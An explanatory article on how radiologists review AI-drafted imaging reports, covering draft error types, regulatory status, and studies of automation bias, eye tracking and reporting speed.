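# Safeguards for radiologists who work from AI-drafted reports

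## How an AI draft reaches the radiologist and what can go wrong

A radiologist is a doctor who interprets medical images, such as X-rays and CT and MRI scans, and sends a written report to the patient's other doctors. Some AI systems now write the first version of that report from the images, and the radiologist edits and signs it. A draft report is the AI-written text before a radiologist has confirmed it.

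AI drafts are attractive because they could save radiologists time. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, an article for the health news outlet STAT, writes that the number of scans is growing much faster than the number of people who can read them. But a wrong draft can pull the radiologist towards its error, and drafts that are usually right can make the radiologist check less carefully. As safeguards, researchers and hospitals can let the radiologist start from a blank report, hold the draft back until the radiologist has read the images, mark the text that nobody has confirmed yet, display how confident the AI is, add a check before signature, train the readers, or monitor what happens afterwards. How much any of these can help depends on how reports are written.

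### Ordinary reporting

A radiologist opens a chest X-ray in an image viewer, which can enlarge the images, adjust the contrast and show an earlier examination beside the new one. The radiologist reads the reason for the examination, looks through the images and dictates the report, which speech recognition transcribes into a separate program, the reporting software.

Many reports begin from a normal template, which is prefilled text describing a normal examination. A chest template might contain the lines "The lungs are clear" and "No pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung), and the radiologist overwrites whatever does not fit. No AI has analyzed the images. A template can also leave a false sentence in a report if the radiologist forgets to change it, but everyone involved knows that the sentence was written before the patient was examined.

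The report has two main parts. The findings describe what the radiologist sees, such as a two-centimetre opacity (a pale patch) in the left lower lung. The impression, which some hospitals call the conclusion, interprets the findings and may recommend a next step, such as repeating the X-ray in six weeks for probable pneumonia. A hurried doctor may read only the impression. Once the radiologist signs the report, it becomes final and other clinicians act on it. Anyone who finds a mistake later has to attach a correction, called an addendum.

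### From the X-ray machine to the template

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts reports on plain radiographs (ordinary X-rays) of every part of the body. A team at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital health system, built it and then studied it in live use from November 2023 to April 2024. A draft takes the following route.

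1. As soon as the technologist finishes the examination, a server receives the images from the hospital's electronic record, together with some clinical data.
2. The software trims the black borders and lays the images out on a single square of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The new study fills the right half. One earlier study, for comparison, fills the left half.
3. A short text goes in alongside the square. It contains the radiologist's name, the type of examination, the reason for it, and the name of the earlier study with the time that has passed since.
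4. One neural network turns the square into numerical features, and a second, a small language model of 125 million parameters, writes the report from those features and the short text. The team had trained the system on the institution's own data, and the output has the form of a house report, with a paragraph of findings and a conclusion.
5. The draft is ready after a median of 3 seconds. It waits as a field inside a template that the radiologist can select in the usual reporting software.
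6. The radiologist selects the template, checks the text against the images, edits it and signs.

A monitoring database records the draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final report and the time taken. In the study, documentation was faster with drafts and reviewers found no difference in accuracy, but the drafts were not randomly assigned.

Because the draft sits in a template, a radiologist can open it before or after studying the images, and these are quite different ways of reading. The system also receives only one earlier study for comparison. An opacity that grows by a millimetre a month looks unchanged from last month, but a radiologist who scrolls back two years will see growth that the system could not detect. Huang and colleagues suggest that more comparison studies might improve the model.

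A draft that appears within seconds can only reflect what the record held at that moment. The Northwestern team had a related tool that scanned the drafts for urgent cases. Six times it raised a flag that the criteria did not support, because the patient's location and the reports on earlier images had reached the record late. Late information could presumably cause errors in the drafts too.

Other developers give their systems more information. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (Harrison.ai, 2026) describes software that takes in the relevant earlier images, the earlier reports and the patient's clinical history. What the radiologist receives can also differ. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, an American company that belongs to the large practice Radiology Partners, says in *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study*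 (2026) that its models produce separate observations. The radiologist confirms, edits or rejects these, and the reporting software builds the full report from the confirmed ones.

Huang and colleagues compare the radiologist to a senior doctor who verifies and edits a trainee's report. The comparison is fair for editing but weaker for verifying, because a senior doctor can ask the trainee why they wrote a sentence and, after a few months, knows what that trainee tends to miss.

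### Software that looks similar

Many products sold as "AI reporting" don't analyze images. Mosaic Clinical Technologies also sells reporting software that lets the radiologist dictate findings in any order, puts each one in the right section of the report and drafts an impression from them. Such software can misplace or garble a finding, but the radiologist has already looked at the images and can check the text against their own reading. When AI drafts the report from the images, the radiologist may read the text before looking at them.

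American law draws nearly the same line. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, confirmed in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that software intended to analyse a medical image remains a device under its oversight. It is more lenient with software that summarises a radiologist's own findings. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the FDA's example, a program that turns those findings into a proposed summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, for the radiologist to revise and finalise. The FDA now exercises "enforcement discretion" over such programs, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules against them. This discretion applies where a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate", but the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised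 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not defined how a developer should judge that.

Some products fall in between. In June, DeepHealth (2026), a subsidiary of the imaging company RadNet, began selling software that collects findings and measurements from separate detection tools, which regulators have already cleared, and uses generative AI to organise them and draft an impression. The language model works from other programs' results, but this makes little difference to the radiologist. A RadNet radiologist whom the company quotes says that "a structured report is already waiting when I open a case". The safeguards for draft reports are relevant whenever text based on AI image findings is on the screen before the radiologist has looked at the images, whatever the product's legal category.

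### What can be wrong in a draft

An invented case shows the problem. A patient in hospital has a chest X-ray on the day after a doctor placed a central line, a catheter in a large vein near the heart. An X-ray from three weeks earlier is on file. The draft reads:

> Findings: Right-sided central line with its tip in good position. Opacity in the left lower lung, unchanged. Heart size normal.
>
> Impression: Unchanged left lower lung opacity.

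The images show two things the draft does not reflect. A thin rim of air separates the top of the right lung from the chest wall. This is a small pneumothorax, a known complication of placing such a line, and it can grow and compress the lung. The opacity on the left is also plainly larger than it was three weeks ago, which might mean an infection that is not responding to treatment, or a tumour.

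The draft therefore omits a finding and includes a false comparison. Drafts can go wrong in at least three other ways, and the table gives an example of each from chest imaging.

| Type of error | In the draft | On the images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented finding | "Small left pleural effusion" | No fluid on either side |
| Missed finding | Nothing about air around the lung | Small right pneumothorax |
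| Wrong side | "Right rib fracture" | Left rib fracture |
| Wrong severity | "Mild" fluid in the lungs | Severe fluid in the lungs |
| False comparison | "Unchanged" opacity | Opacity larger than before |

The categories overlap. A fracture reported on the wrong side is strictly also one invented fracture and one missed one, so two research teams can count the errors in the same draft differently. More importantly, the types differ in how a radiologist can catch them. Four of the five put a false sentence in the draft, and a radiologist who checks every sentence against the images has a fair chance of catching it. A missed finding leaves no sentence to check, so the radiologist can catch it only by searching the images as if there were no draft.

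All of these problems occur with real systems, but there are few good figures on how often. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told the journalist Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and that they can still hallucinate, with large differences between models. This is an expert's summary and doesn't include error rates. Anderson (2025), in the daily bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America, reports a similar judgement from Scott Adams, a radiologist in Saskatchewan, who finds that the inaccuracies in drafts are often subtle.

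The missed pneumothorax has a close parallel at Northwestern. Between February and April 2024 the team's flagging tool, running silently in the background, screened the draft texts of 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed attention. Huang and colleagues later identified 33 such cases from the radiologists' signed reports, and the tool had missed nine. The radiologists had described all but one of those nine as small, suspected or uncertain. The drafts contained a statement that there was no significant pneumothorax. The word "significant" makes such a sentence hard to fault and easy to misread, because a hurried reader will take it as a denial. (These were drafts that the system generated for every X-ray, whether or not a radiologist opened them.)

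Developers cannot solve this problem by testing each finding separately. Conventional radiology AI looks for one condition, and a company can measure how often it is right. A drafting model may describe thousands, each with a location, a severity and a change over time. Louis Blankemeier, who heads Cognita, the AI laboratory that builds Mosaic's models, told Palmer that testing them all would be infeasible. Testing will therefore miss some errors, which the radiologist has to catch in the draft.

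### How the error gets past the radiologist

If the radiologist signs the invented draft as it stands, accepting "unchanged" is a commission error, which means accepting something wrong that the AI stated. Missing the pneumothorax is an omission error, which means missing something because the AI did not mention it. The distinction depends on the draft's wording. If the draft had said "No pneumothorax", the same miss would be a commission error, because the radiologist would have accepted a false statement. Chest reports contain many stock negatives like this one, so anyone who counts these errors should decide beforehand how to classify such misses.

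A radiologist can also sign a wrong report because of anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer one has seen. The radiologist compares the two X-rays, thinks the opacity looks bigger, and softens the draft's "unchanged" to "not significantly changed". Without the draft, the same radiologist might have dictated "larger". A trainee's preliminary report could have the same effect.

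Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Here the radiologist sees the growth but leaves the sentence unchanged, assuming that software compares two images more exactly than a human eye can. The software's opacity adds to this bias. Neural networks typically don't show how they reached a result, and radiologists who disagree with one are left wondering whether it detected something they cannot see (Knowable Magazine, 2026).

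Automation complacency is checking less because the machine is usually right. After several hundred good drafts, the radiologist stops opening the earlier X-ray and enlarging the top of each lung. They therefore miss both the pneumothorax and the growth of the opacity. They feel no conflict with the draft because they have not formed their own view.

Writers do not use these terms consistently. Knowable Magazine's main text links complacency to false negatives, where the radiologist trusts an AI that has overlooked something, while its graphic links complacency to declining vigilance. The second sense is more useful for draft reports, because a radiologist who checks laxly misses false statements as easily as omissions. Nina Kottler, Mosaic's chief medical AI officer, told the magazine that bias and complacency both come down to "letting the AI change the radiologist's level of suspicion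 without realizing it".

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Information about the AI's reliability might help a radiologist who saw the growth and deferred to the AI, but it will do little for one who did not look. A hospital that only compares drafts with signed reports cannot tell these radiologists apart, because both signed the same text.

Radiologists can't protect themselves by distrusting every draft either. Knowable Magazine puts the average human error rate in diagnostic imaging at 3 to 5 percent, so a correct draft will sometimes contain a finding that the radiologist would have missed. Kottler also describes how a radiologist can see the AI make one silly mistake and dismiss it from then on. Radiologists have to judge whether each draft is right, and experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice suggest that even experienced readers find this hard.

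### Approval and use in late 2026

Three developers of drafting software have announced FDA breakthrough device designations. The first was for Cognita's chest X-ray model, which Hall (2026) reported on 5 March in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*. Aidoc (2026) announced one on 25 June for First Read, which also drafts chest X-ray reports. Harrison.ai announced its own at the end of November.

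The FDA's Breakthrough Device designation speeds up a device's development and review, but it does not allow the company to sell the device. According to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* page, a company may apply at any time before it asks for permission to market the device. The device must offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition and meet one of four further criteria. The company then gets closer contact with FDA staff while it plans its studies, and priority when it submits the results. By 30 June 2026 the FDA had granted 1,320 designations, and 210 of those devices, about 16 percent, had received marketing authorisation. That share will rise as recent entrants finish their studies, but it is far too low to presume that a designated device will be approved.

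A designation can also cover less than the whole product. First Read is a broad chest X-ray tool, but Aidoc states in a footnote that the designation covers four life-threatening findings. Clearance of a company's earlier products does not extend to its drafting software. Aidoc and Harrison.ai both have cleared products that detect or flag findings, but neither company's drafting software is cleared. The FDA generally may not disclose a designation before it authorises the device, so other developers may hold one without having announced it.

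The FDA does not appear to have authorised any product that drafts reports from images. Palmer reported in June that it had authorised none. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June. Only two opened a new device category, one for neurological classification and one for assessing burns. In November Mosaic and Harrison.ai still described their drafting models as investigational. A smaller company could have received clearance since the summer without publicity, but the first company to be cleared would have every reason to announce it.

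Hospitals may learn less than they expect from a drafting product's authorisation, when it comes. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) reports that a notable number of breakthrough devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That pathway typically does not require clinical trials, so a drafting product could in principle pass through it before anyone has measured how often radiologists catch its mistakes.

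a2z Radiology AI (2026) has a CE mark, the European certification, for software that detects 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis and supports report drafting. The company says the product is neither FDA-cleared nor commercially available in the United States.

American radiologists still use drafts, under research protocols that an ethics board has approved. The largest published count by far is from Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which says its models had drafted reports on nearly 8 million examinations for radiologists to review by 22 October 2026, at an average of more than 37,000 a day. The company counts every draft its models produced, whether or not a radiologist kept it. Radiologists also report 100,000 examinations a day on Mosaic's dictation software, but that is a separate figure, and most of those examinations involve no image-reading draft. Independent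 researchers have examined far fewer drafts. The five-month Northwestern study included 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with a draft, about a third of what Mosaic's models now draft in a day.

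## What radiologists do when AI advice is wrong

Measuring how often radiologists catch a wrong draft requires drafts with known errors, which few researchers have made. Researchers have studied an older kind of advice much more, in which software suggests a category for an image or marks a spot on it. They deliberately include some wrong advice and count how often radiologists follow it. Most of these experiments use mammograms (X-rays of the breast), because radiologists already rate them on a fixed scale, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up shows which ratings were right.

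### Wrong categories

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very probably cancer). A 3 usually leads to an early repeat examination, and a 4 usually leads to a biopsy. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

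| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, inexperienced readers got two or three of the 12 mammograms right on average, and very experienced readers got five or six. The three experience groups performed almost equally well when the advice was correct. A department that looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss how much its junior staff depended on the software.

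The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the suspicion of cancer. Perhaps junior radiologists find it hard to overrule a cancer warning. Overestimating the risk feels safer than underestimating it, but it can send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

The fall from 80 to 20 percent may not be entirely due to the AI's advice, because nobody read the same mammograms without a suggestion. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians read chest X-rays with several forms of AI advice or with none. They did much worse on the cases that the AI got wrong, but they did about as badly on those cases when they saw no AI output. Some images are hard for both physicians and AI. Case difficulty is less of a concern in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, because simulated errors need not fall on the hardest mammograms,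 as a real model's errors tend to. The cases would also have to be very hard to explain the whole 60-point drop, but they could still explain part of it.

A reader can also be wrong without following the AI. If the AI suggests 4 and the truth is 2, a reader who answers 3 has made an error but hasn't adopted the suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts an error as automation bias only when the answer matches the AI's wrong one. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the three groups in the table gave wrong ratings about 80, 75 and 55 percent of the time, from least to most experienced. Those percentages are an upper limit on how often readers followed the suggestion, because some of the wrong ratings may not have matched it.

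*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' performance with and without AI. They looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries, once with AI marks and once without. Some marks pointed at harmless variants in the anatomy. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark on the screen. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The AI's advice must have caused most of these changes, because the scans were the same.

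Experience therefore eliminated the effect of wrong AI advice in one experiment and reduced it by about half in the other. The aneurysm experiment had only nine readers in all, too few to show that wrong advice doesn't affect senior radiologists, and the next study found a large effect in people who had read mammograms for many years.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues used real software and its real mistakes in *Automation bias in action* (*Radiology*, July 2026). Ten readers from the British national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial tool from Lunit. The tool outlines suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100, and it displayed those that scored 10 or more. The team deliberately included many cases that the software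 had got wrong. It had missed 14 cancers and marked something on 14 mammograms without cancer. It was right in the other 32 cases.

On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, or from 10 cancers to five or six. The readers had found most of these cancers earlier on the same images, so difficulty cannot explain the fall. The software had left the cancers unmarked but had made no false statement about them.

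The result was the opposite for the false alarms. Median specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that the readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with two marks scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it unaided, but only two did when they could see the marks. A low score may have reassured them that the suspicious area was unlikely to be cancer. Taib and colleagues conclude that readers can dismiss false marks and that vendors should concentrate on avoiding missed cancers.

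That is a reasonable reading, but the readers may instead have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round. That would explain why they both found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms on these 28 cases. Everyone read with AI second, so familiarity with a test set where cancers were far more common than in screening could have contributed. The 32-point drop is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the missing mark may not account for all of it.

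False marks misled the aneurysm readers, though not the breast readers, so it would be rash to assume that false positives are harmless. The breast readers saw a score beside each mark and had years of practice at dismissing benign-looking shadows. An inexperienced reader who sees an unscored mark on a brain artery has much less to help them judge whether it is false.

### Following the advice, or giving up a correct reading

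Radiologists can see wrong advice before or after forming their own view. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested both. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart. They read unaided in the first round, with the AI's suggested category in the second, and with both the category and a heatmap in the third. The heatmap was a coloured overlay of the areas that most influenced the AI's output.

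The researchers did not tell the radiologists that they had moved 30% of the AI's categories up or down by one step, enough to make them wrong without making them look absurd. In each AI round, the radiologists saw the advice before doing their own reading in 180 readings of altered cases, and after it in another 180.

| Response to an altered category | Category only | Category and heatmap | Adjusted odds ratio for the heatmap (95% interval) |
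| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice first: the reader followed it | 36.1% | 17.8% | 0.56 (0.44–0.71) |
| Advice second: the reader gave up a correct rating for it | 33.9% | 17.2% | 0.61 (0.48–0.78) |

The paper calls the behaviour in the second row anchoring-related revision bias, but automation bias describes it better. Anchoring would mean sticking to a first answer, whereas these readers gave up a correct first category because of the AI's advice.

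The first row probably includes some coincidences, because a reader who would have chosen the wrong category anyway counts as having followed the AI. The second row doesn't have this problem, because the reader had already recorded a correct rating. If the first rating was wrong in some of the 180 cases, readers gave up more than a third of their correct ratings.

Junior radiologists were more susceptible, following advice shown first 41.7% of the time, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. Although the order of the groups is believable, each level had only two readers, so the sizes of the differences are unreliable.

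Heatmaps look like an easy way to make radiologists less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but the adjusted analysis shows a smaller effect than the halving that the headline figures suggest. An odds ratio compares the odds of following wrong advice with and without the heatmap. The raw counts would give a ratio of about 0.4 in both rows, but the adjusted ratios are nearer 0.6. With a starting rate of 36%, a ratio of 0.56 lowers the rate to roughly 24%, rather than 18%.

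The design may also have made the heatmaps seem more helpful than they are. They always came in the last round, when the radiologists were seeing the examinations for the third time. The researchers also altered the category, so if the heatmap still came from the model's original analysis, it would not match the altered category. A radiologist who saw "suspicious" beside an unremarkable overlay would then have had a clue that the advice was wrong. When a real model makes a mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may well support the wrong answer.

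The interface in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues included a heatmap, as the screenshots in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* show, but wrong AI advice still misled the readers. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the AI flagged something but not why, and that it can make an incorrect assessment more convincing.

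### Looking less, or looking and deferring

Taib and colleagues also tracked where their readers looked, because accuracy figures cannot show whether a reader who missed a cancer searched less or saw it and deferred to the software. An eye tracker records fixations, the short periods when the eye rests on one spot and takes in detail.

Readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it on the cancers the software had missed. On the false alarms, their fixations shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds with AI. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, and Pesapane's essay does much the same, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false alarms. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" where the software had not marked the right area.

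The direction of the difference fits that explanation, but its size does not fit well. In a 25-second reading, it amounts to about 11 fixations instead of 12. One lost fixation seems unlikely to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found before. The average also covers the whole reading, so it doesn't show whether readers ever looked at the cancer. They may have missed the spot in their search, or they may have seen it and judged it harmless, possibly because the software had not marked it. A more thorough search would address the first problem but do little for the second.

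Less looking does not always go with worse reading either. On the false alarms, readers looked more briefly and cleared more cases correctly.

Taib and colleagues also told Hall that correct suggestions did not change the readers' gaze. But the readers could not know which suggestions were correct, because an unmarked mammogram gives no sign of whether the software has missed something. More likely, the test set was too small to show a slight change. It had only six cases in which the software correctly marked nothing, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

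A second eye-tracking study suggests that AI shifts radiologists' attention more than it reduces it. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports on 12 screening radiologists who read mammograms with and without AI marks. They spent more time on the areas that the software had marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This is efficient when the marks are right, but a cancer outside the marked areas gets less of the radiologist's time.

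AI drafts are usually of chest X-ray reports, but the eye-tracking evidence for chest X-rays is even more limited. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* used only three readers and simulated CAD marks, and its main analysis excluded the false marks.

The best evidence that radiologists defer to wrong advice comes from the Milan study. When its readers rated the images before seeing the advice, they gave up a correct rating in about a third of the altered cases. They had already found the right answer, so poor search cannot explain why they changed it. The false marks on brain arteries also suggest deference, since a mark draws the reader's eye to the harmless variant and the mistake is to accept the software's interpretation of it.

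Radiologists give mixed reasons for changing their minds. Trainees in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* gave reasons whenever they changed a rating after seeing AI output. Some said the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. These self-reports are weak evidence because people who defer to the AI without noticing cannot report it.

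Both failures probably occur, in different situations. When the AI misses something, radiologists may miss it too because they search less or more narrowly, though the gaze data do not prove this. When the AI asserts something false, at least some readers look, see that it is wrong and defer to it anyway. In the invented chest X-ray draft, the unmentioned pneumothorax is an error of the first kind, like the unmarked cancers. The growing opacity that the draft called "unchanged" is an error of the second kind, like the altered categories.

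### From categories and marks to draft text

These experiments cover only some of the errors a draft can contain. A shifted category resembles a wrong severity, an unmarked cancer resembles a missed finding, and a false mark resembles an invented one. None of the experiments tested a false comparison with an earlier examination or a finding on the wrong side. Wrong categories are also unusually hard to reject, because two good radiologists can disagree about whether a mammogram belongs in category 3 or 4, and a reader who is torn between them has little reason to reject the AI's choice. A draft that puts a fracture on the wrong side of the rib cage is much easier to refute.

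The error rates in these studies were far higher than a hospital would accept. Dratsch et al. and the Milan team made 30% of the advice wrong, excluding the ten training cases in Cologne, and the software was wrong in 28 of Taib's 60 cases. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how many cancers are missed per year. It is less clear whether they overstate or understate how often a reader accepts a given error. A reader who keeps seeing bad advice may become suspicious and then catch more errors than a reader whose last 500 drafts were fine.

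Research on visual search suggests that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that readers miss a larger share of disease as disease becomes rarer. The same may be true of errors in drafts, although this is an inference from finding disease in images to finding errors in text. If so, the experiments underestimate automation complacency, which develops over time as the AI builds a good track record. Ten correct suggestions in a row are a very short track record, and Taib's readers had little previous experience with AI.

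No patient depended on the answers in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives this as one reason the results do not show how large the effect is in practice. Radiologists who are responsible for a signed report may check more carefully than volunteers in a study. But volunteers could be more careful than they are at work, because they have no waiting list or phone calls and know their accuracy is being studied. It is not clear which influence is stronger.

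That leaves the text itself. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves and so makes automation bias more likely. There are also more mundane reasons to expect a stronger pull:

- A draft is already the product. The radiologist in a mammography experiment had to enter a category, whereas a wrong sentence in a draft stays in the report unless somebody changes it.
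- One draft makes many claims, and checking them all takes longer than checking one category.
- A mark shows the reader where to look. A sentence such as "mild fluid in the lungs" leaves the reader to find the evidence.
- A draft with eight good sentences looks complete, which may make it harder to notice that a ninth is missing.

Draft text might also sway radiologists less than a score or heatmap would. A radiologist can check "unchanged since the earlier examination" by opening that examination, but a bare "category 4" gives them nothing specific to check. Radiologists are also used to editing text, because they spend their careers correcting trainees' reports, speech-recognition errors and templates, and they have no such habit with heatmaps. The machine's authority may also matter less than expected. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from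 a supposed AI or a supposed human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent. If people are prone to take advice whatever its source, a draft from software may be about as dangerous as one from a respected colleague.

The closest study to a direct test is *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024). Eighty-five doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, each judged 80 chest X-rays. The AI named one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 images with the AI's answer alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The team had trained the model on passages from real reports that link a finding to its evidence in the image, so the written explanations sounded like radiology reports. These explanations led to significant over-reliance, which adding the heatmap reduced.

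In the same experiment, participants were more likely to agree with a wrong AI answer when its explanation contained mostly correct information. Similarly, a draft that describes the heart, the ribs and the central line correctly might make its one false sentence more believable.

This is evidence that report-like wording can sway readers, and it counts for more than intuitions about fluency. But the text was added to the AI's answer, and participants rated their agreement with that answer rather than editing a report. They also knew less about chest X-rays than the people who edit such reports. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tests several formats of AI-written explanation with 101 radiologists in the United States. They diagnosed 20 selected cases and did not correct drafts either.

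*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to working from an AI-drafted report. Eight junior readers filled in a chest X-ray template with drop-down lists, which either started at "none" and "normal" or already contained the AI's gradings. Their eye movements did not differ significantly between the two. This is mildly reassuring about how they searched the images, but the comparison pools the AI's correct and incorrect gradings, and a study of eight readers could easily miss a modest difference. The readers changed some of the AI's gradings, but they agreed less well with a panel of experts than the AI did on its own, so on balance their changes made the reports worse.

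Nobody seems to have directly compared how much draft text and other forms of advice influence radiologists. That would require an experiment that randomly assigns each radiologist to see the same error as a category, a mark on the image or a sentence in a draft.

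## What drafts do to speed and accuracy

Radiologists usually finish a report sooner when they start from an AI draft, and reviewers have mostly rated the results as no worse than reports written without one. These findings are weak evidence of the catch rate, which is the share of wrong drafts that the radiologist corrects before signing. A radiologist who corrects very few wrong drafts can still have a good average rating if most drafts are right.

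### How much time a draft saves

In an early pilot, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) asked one board-certified radiologist and two residents to report 20 chest CTs each. Each reader started from a draft for half of the scans and from a normal template for the other half, and the team swapped the two halves between readers. To make the drafts, the team had GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, write the findings from the original human report into a normal template, so no AI had analysed the scans. In half of the cases, GPT-4 also added one to three seeded errors, which are mistakes put into a draft on purpose.

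Huang and colleagues timed radiologists' use of drafts in routine work at Northwestern. They compared the 11,980 X-rays reported with a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported just before they first used one. Radiologists without drafts did not get faster over the same period, so a general speed-up in the department probably doesn't explain why reporting was faster with drafts. But the radiologists with access could choose when to use a draft, and they may have used it more on easy X-rays.

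The best-controlled comparison is *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study at three Chinese hospitals. It randomly assigned 20 residents with one to three years' experience to work with or without drafts from a small model called Janus-Pro-CXR. For each of 296 patients, one resident wrote a report with a draft and another wrote one without. A senior radiologist then reviewed and revised the reports before the hospital issued a final one.

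| Study | Time without a draft | Time with a draft | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acosta and colleagues, chest CT (median) | 573 seconds | 435 seconds | 24% |
| Huang and colleagues, all X-rays (mean) | 189.2 seconds | 159.8 seconds | 15.5% |
| Bai and colleagues, chest X-ray (mean) | 147.6 seconds | 120.6 seconds | 18.3% |

The pilot's 24 percent gain is relative to reports that started from a normal template, which is also prefilled text. The gain over dictating onto a blank page could be larger or smaller. A study can separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the template by adding a free-text condition, as Khoobi and colleagues did in their gaze study.

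The averages also hide large differences between readers. One reader in the pilot cut their mean time from 717 to 398 seconds, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015. (The second reader's median fell slightly, so a few long cases probably account for the rise.) Samir Abboud, who heads emergency radiology at Northwestern and co-wrote the study, says in Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* that his own X-ray reports went from 75 seconds at best to about 45. That saving of about 30 seconds is almost the same as his hospital's average, but it is 40 percent of his reporting time, compared with 15.5 percent for the hospital.

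The radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues saw a similar spread in a reader study, in which radiologists read a fixed set of cases under different conditions. Reading time for chest X-rays fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds with drafts, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, which also notes that the corresponding author disclosed employment with the model's developer. But one reader, who the researchers said "tended to be skeptical of the AI-generated reports throughout the study", became slower, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*.

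Speed is hard to use as a measure of success because checking a draft takes time. A department that rewards the largest time savings may be rewarding the radiologists who check least. A sceptical radiologist who saves little time may be wasting it on good drafts or may be the only one checking them properly, and reading times alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Whether the signed reports are as accurate

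In the pilot, an experienced radiologist reviewed all the signed reports for clinically significant errors and found about 8 in the 30 reports written with drafts (0.27 per report) and about 11 in the 29 written with the normal template (0.38 per report). The difference was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance.

Acosta and colleagues analyzed the drafts with seeded errors separately and found no significant difference from the template, but this comparison rests on about 15 reports. They also counted every significant error in the signed reports without saying how many of the seeded ones had survived, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from their results. A reader might have corrected all the seeded errors and missed something else, or signed a seeded error and avoided a mistake of their own.

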